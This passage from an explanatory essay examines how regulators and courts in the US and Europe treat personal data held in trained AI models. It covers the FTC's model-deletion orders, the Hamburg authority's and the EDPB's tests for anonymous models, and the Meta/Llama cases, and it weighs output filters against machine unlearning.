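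Chopra wrote that the order to delete whole models made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and called this an important course correction. In two settlements in 2019, the FTC had let Google and YouTube keep technology improved with illegally obtained data about children, and had let Facebook keep its face recognition technology. Everalbum paid no penalty, so if it had only had to remove a few people's records, it would have kept most of what it had gained.

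Destroying a model also avoids the problem of testing whether it has forgotten. Everalbum had to swear to each deletion under penalty of perjury and report on its compliance a year later. The FTC said it would make that report public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. A sworn statement can't rule out a hidden copy, but an employee or a customer could notice that the old model was still running.

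Two later cases applied the remedy to other kinds of misconduct. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built with them. The FTC objected mainly to how Rite Aid had used the technology, which had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters.

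### Hamburg's view that a language model contains nobody

European law starts instead from whether the model itself contains personal data, a question scholars had already debated in 2018. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, concluded in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data.

Its main argument was that individual tokens don't identify anyone. A model might split the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its parameters record only how such pieces relate to one another in different contexts. The authority contrasted these fragments with the kinds of information that the EU's Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as a vehicle identification number, which identifies one car and through it the owner.

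The authority also argued that attacks to recover training data take specialist skill and a lot of time, that attackers need the original training data to confirm what they find, and that some attacks might be illegal in Germany. The law counts only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, so the authority doubted that such attacks made the model personal data.

As a result, if a chatbot gave false information about someone, that person could ask its operator to correct or erase the output, but not to change the model. A company could also keep using a model that another company had trained unlawfully.

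The argument about tokens is weak because an ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which identifies anyone alone. The test should be whether the model can put the tokens back in the right order, as GPT-2 did with a private individual's phone number. The authority was right that nobody can reconstruct a model's whole training set, but that doesn't protect a person whose own record the model reproduces intact.

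Its argument about effort is better, especially for a model that only a few employees can use, but it is less convincing for public chatbots. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch, responding to a consultation by Germany's federal data protection commissioner, points out that users can extract training data with prompts as simple as "Who is..." (*Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, 2025). An attacker can also misuse an address without confirming that it came from the training data.

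### The Board's test for an anonymous model

In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The Board wrote that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

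A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of getting such data from its answers, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data, so a model that anyone can download may need to resist more kinds of attack than one that stays inside a company. A model built to provide information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

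Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so good average results aren't enough. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 million customers' records and one record in 10,000 is easy to recover. The model fails the test because it exposes 1,000 people, even though the other 99.99% of customers are protected.

The company has to document its case. The Board suggests tests for membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data, among others, but warns that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covers. If the company can't show that it took effective measures, the authority can find that it failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

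This test is less strict than exact unlearning in one way, because a record may still slightly influence the parameters as long as nobody can recover information about the person. A filter on a chatbot's answers is not enough on its own, because authorities must also consider people with direct access to the model, and the Board notes that measures applied to outputs may do nothing against direct extraction.

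When a company has trained a model unlawfully, authorities can fine it, temporarily limit its use of the data or order it to erase part of the data set. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole data set, the model or both. Any remedy must be proportionate, so authorities have to weigh the risks to people and the seriousness of the breach against what is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether the company could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining the model, which is the Board's example.

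Unlearning also appears in the opinion's list of optional safeguards. Many companies train on personal data without consent, on the legal ground that they have a legitimate interest in doing so. If people's own interests seem to outweigh the company's, extra safeguards can help the company justify the training. The Board suggests letting people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, so that the company can assess "relevant unlearning techniques". The Board comes no closer to asking for unlearning in the opinion, and it doesn't specify what result the techniques must achieve.

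The opinion does give developers another reason to want unlearning to work. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, as long as that involves no personal data, so the earlier breach doesn't make later use unlawful. Everalbum didn't have this option, because the order against it covered models based on how they had been trained. So far, the European option is of limited use for language models, because researchers keep recovering supposedly forgotten facts from them. This makes it hard to show that the remaining risk is insignificant.

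### Meta's chatbot and two German courts

In June 2024, Meta was preparing to train its Llama models, which power the Meta AI chatbot, on European users' Facebook and Instagram content. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, arguing in part that users would have no effective right to be forgotten because they could object only to future use of their data. Meta delayed the plan at the Irish authority's request, then announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with adults' public posts.

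On 22 May 2025, a court in Cologne heard a consumer agency's request for a provisional ban. Pesch's *AI hot mess* describes the hearing using the minutes and the accounts of two people who attended, one of them from the agency's side. Both told Pesch that the head of the Hamburg authority abandoned his 2024 position during the hearing and announced that he would try to stop Meta in Germany. The official minutes record that he made a statement but not what he said.

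The court refused the ban the next day. Meta began training on 27 May, and the Hamburg authority dropped its plan for emergency measures in favour of a consistent European position. A Dutch foundation then applied to a court in Schleswig-Holstein, which dismissed the case in August because it wasn't urgent enough. Both cases were about whether Meta could train on the data, so neither court had to decide whether Meta must remove a person's data from a model it had already trained.

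The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that models incorporate training data "irrevocably" and that current technology can't remove the data's influence. An objection would work only for future training.

This is too strong as a technical claim, because Meta could remove the data's influence by retraining. Pesch says that removing data from a language model is usually laborious but possible, contrary to what developers claim. But this distinction makes little practical difference to someone who has just found the objection form. Meta can keep a person's data out with almost no effort if they object before training, but removing it afterwards would take work that neither court had ordered.

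### California's definition and Europe's routine enforcement

California's Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. Californians can ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them, so a company can no longer refuse simply because the information is in an AI system rather than a database.

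The bill doesn't explain how to delete information from a model. Much of what a language model learns probably falls outside the right to deletion, because state law excludes publicly available information and the right covers only what the business collected directly from the person. Under the bill's wording, a company could also argue that a chatbot with a reliable filter isn't "capable" of outputting the information, even if the model inside it is.

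In 2025, European authorities checked how organisations handle erasure requests in general. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that 32 authorities took part and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The authorities rated overall compliance as "average" and identified seven recurring problems, none about trained models. Organisations lacked written procedures and staff training, gave people too little information, misapplied the exceptions and struggled to decide how long to keep data. Some had trouble deleting data from backups, and others used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data.

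The last of these is relevant to models because a company that relies on a model being anonymous makes the same kind of claim. Otherwise, many organisations were still struggling with the database problems that Fosch Villaronga and colleagues had described in 2017. Most of the 32 authorities were gathering facts rather than running formal investigations, so the results don't show that companies with trained models were complying. The Board suggested further guidance on matters such as backups, exceptions and retention periods.

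### Different laws ask for different kinds of forgetting

Bogen and colleagues argue that people expect unlearning to serve several legal aims that no single method can meet. In their best-known example, a developer removes every picture of Spider-Man from the training data, but the model might still draw him from a description because it has learned about spiders, masks and superheroes from other pictures. Removing the pictures may therefore not prevent output that looks too much like a protected character. Suppressing that output might solve this legal problem, but it wouldn't help a photographer who objects to having their pictures used for training at all.

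They also distinguish a model from its outputs, and those outputs from what people do with them. Unlearning can't stop a user from supplying a forgotten fact in the prompt or misusing an answer that looks harmless.

Applying their distinction to the rules and orders above gives quite different answers:

| Legal aim | Is an output filter enough? | Is exact unlearning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with the Everalbum order | No, because the model still exists | No, because the company still used the photos to develop the model |
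| Making a model anonymous under the Board's test | Not if people can extract data directly | Only if data about everyone else is also safe |
| Stopping a false statement about a person | Often | Not if the model made the statement up |
| Erasure under Hamburg's 2024 view | Yes, if it reliably covers the output | Not required |

The third row matters because, as Pesch notes, language models can invent facts even about people who don't appear in their training data. In such cases, there is no record to put in a forget set. Removing true information about a person could also leave the model with even less to base its answers on.

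### Are output filters enough?

One argument for accepting filters is that most people who complain about a chatbot want it to stop telling others something about them, and a filter can do that within hours. Retraining a large model for each person would be very expensive, and approximate unlearning may not work and may also harm other people. Pesch points to research suggesting that removing some data from a language model can make the remaining data easier to extract. For this reason, she thinks filters might adequately protect people's interests in individual cases.

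The 2014 Google ruling is also a precedent, since it required only suppression. The Board lists output filters among the measures that can reduce the risks of using a model.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that would clarify when developers may filter a model's outputs instead of removing data from the model. It concerns especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, that gets into a model despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove such data on finding it, unless removal would take disproportionate effort. In that case, the developer would have to stop the model from using the data in its outputs and prevent others from accessing the data.

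The analogy with Google is limited because Google only linked to information on a newspaper's website, while a developer whose model has memorised the page holds the information itself. Pesch warns that language models can undermine rights people have already exercised elsewhere, since a chatbot may repeat something that a website has deleted or a search engine no longer shows.

Filters can also block too much. In 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. A filter that works by name may also block answers about other people with the same name. To run it, the company must keep a list of the people who asked to be forgotten, which is itself personal data.

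The most serious objection is that a filter protects people only while the company controls access to the model, so it barely helps with a downloadable model such as Llama. For a hosted chatbot, blocking the output is a reasonable answer to many complaints if the filter withstands clever questions and the company trained the model lawfully. It is a poor answer for someone whose data the company had no right to use, because the company still benefits from that data, as Everalbum would have.
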